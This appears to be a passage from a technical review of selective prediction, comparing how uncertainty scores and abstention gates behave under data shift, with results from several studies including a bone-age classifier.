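| Goring and colleagues | The true distribution, in the main tests | None |

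None of these studies measured selective risk on data from a new source. Fishkov and colleagues trained networks to read numbers from images of four handwritten digits, then checked whether the networks' uncertainty scores could tell these images from others. The epistemic scores did best, with AUROCs of about 0.82, compared with 0.80 for total uncertainty and 0.71 for noise. So a score that is good at spotting unfamiliar images can be worse at ranking familiar ones. Rejection by feature density is also meant for unfamiliar images, but it helped much less on real images than on synthetic ones.

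For each dataset, Rubi and Katz picked the input variable that best tracked the errors and treated the 20% of cases with the highest values of that variable as shifted. On these cases, the abstention rate rose by 19 percentage points for the gate, 13 to 17 for ensemble disagreement, and 5 for width. But the training data contained similar cases, so these results show how the rules respond to difficult inputs, not unfamiliar ones.

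In Rubi and Katz's bone-age results, a gate set to accept 90% of the validation images accepted only 68% of the 200 test images, and one set to accept 30% accepted none. They attribute this to the small test set, but chance variation among 200 images would change an acceptance rate of 90% by only about two percentage points. The test images may have differed from the validation images, or the validation set may have been too small to set a threshold. Unlabelled images from the test source could be used to restore the intended acceptance rate, but not to check whether the gate still accepted the right cases.
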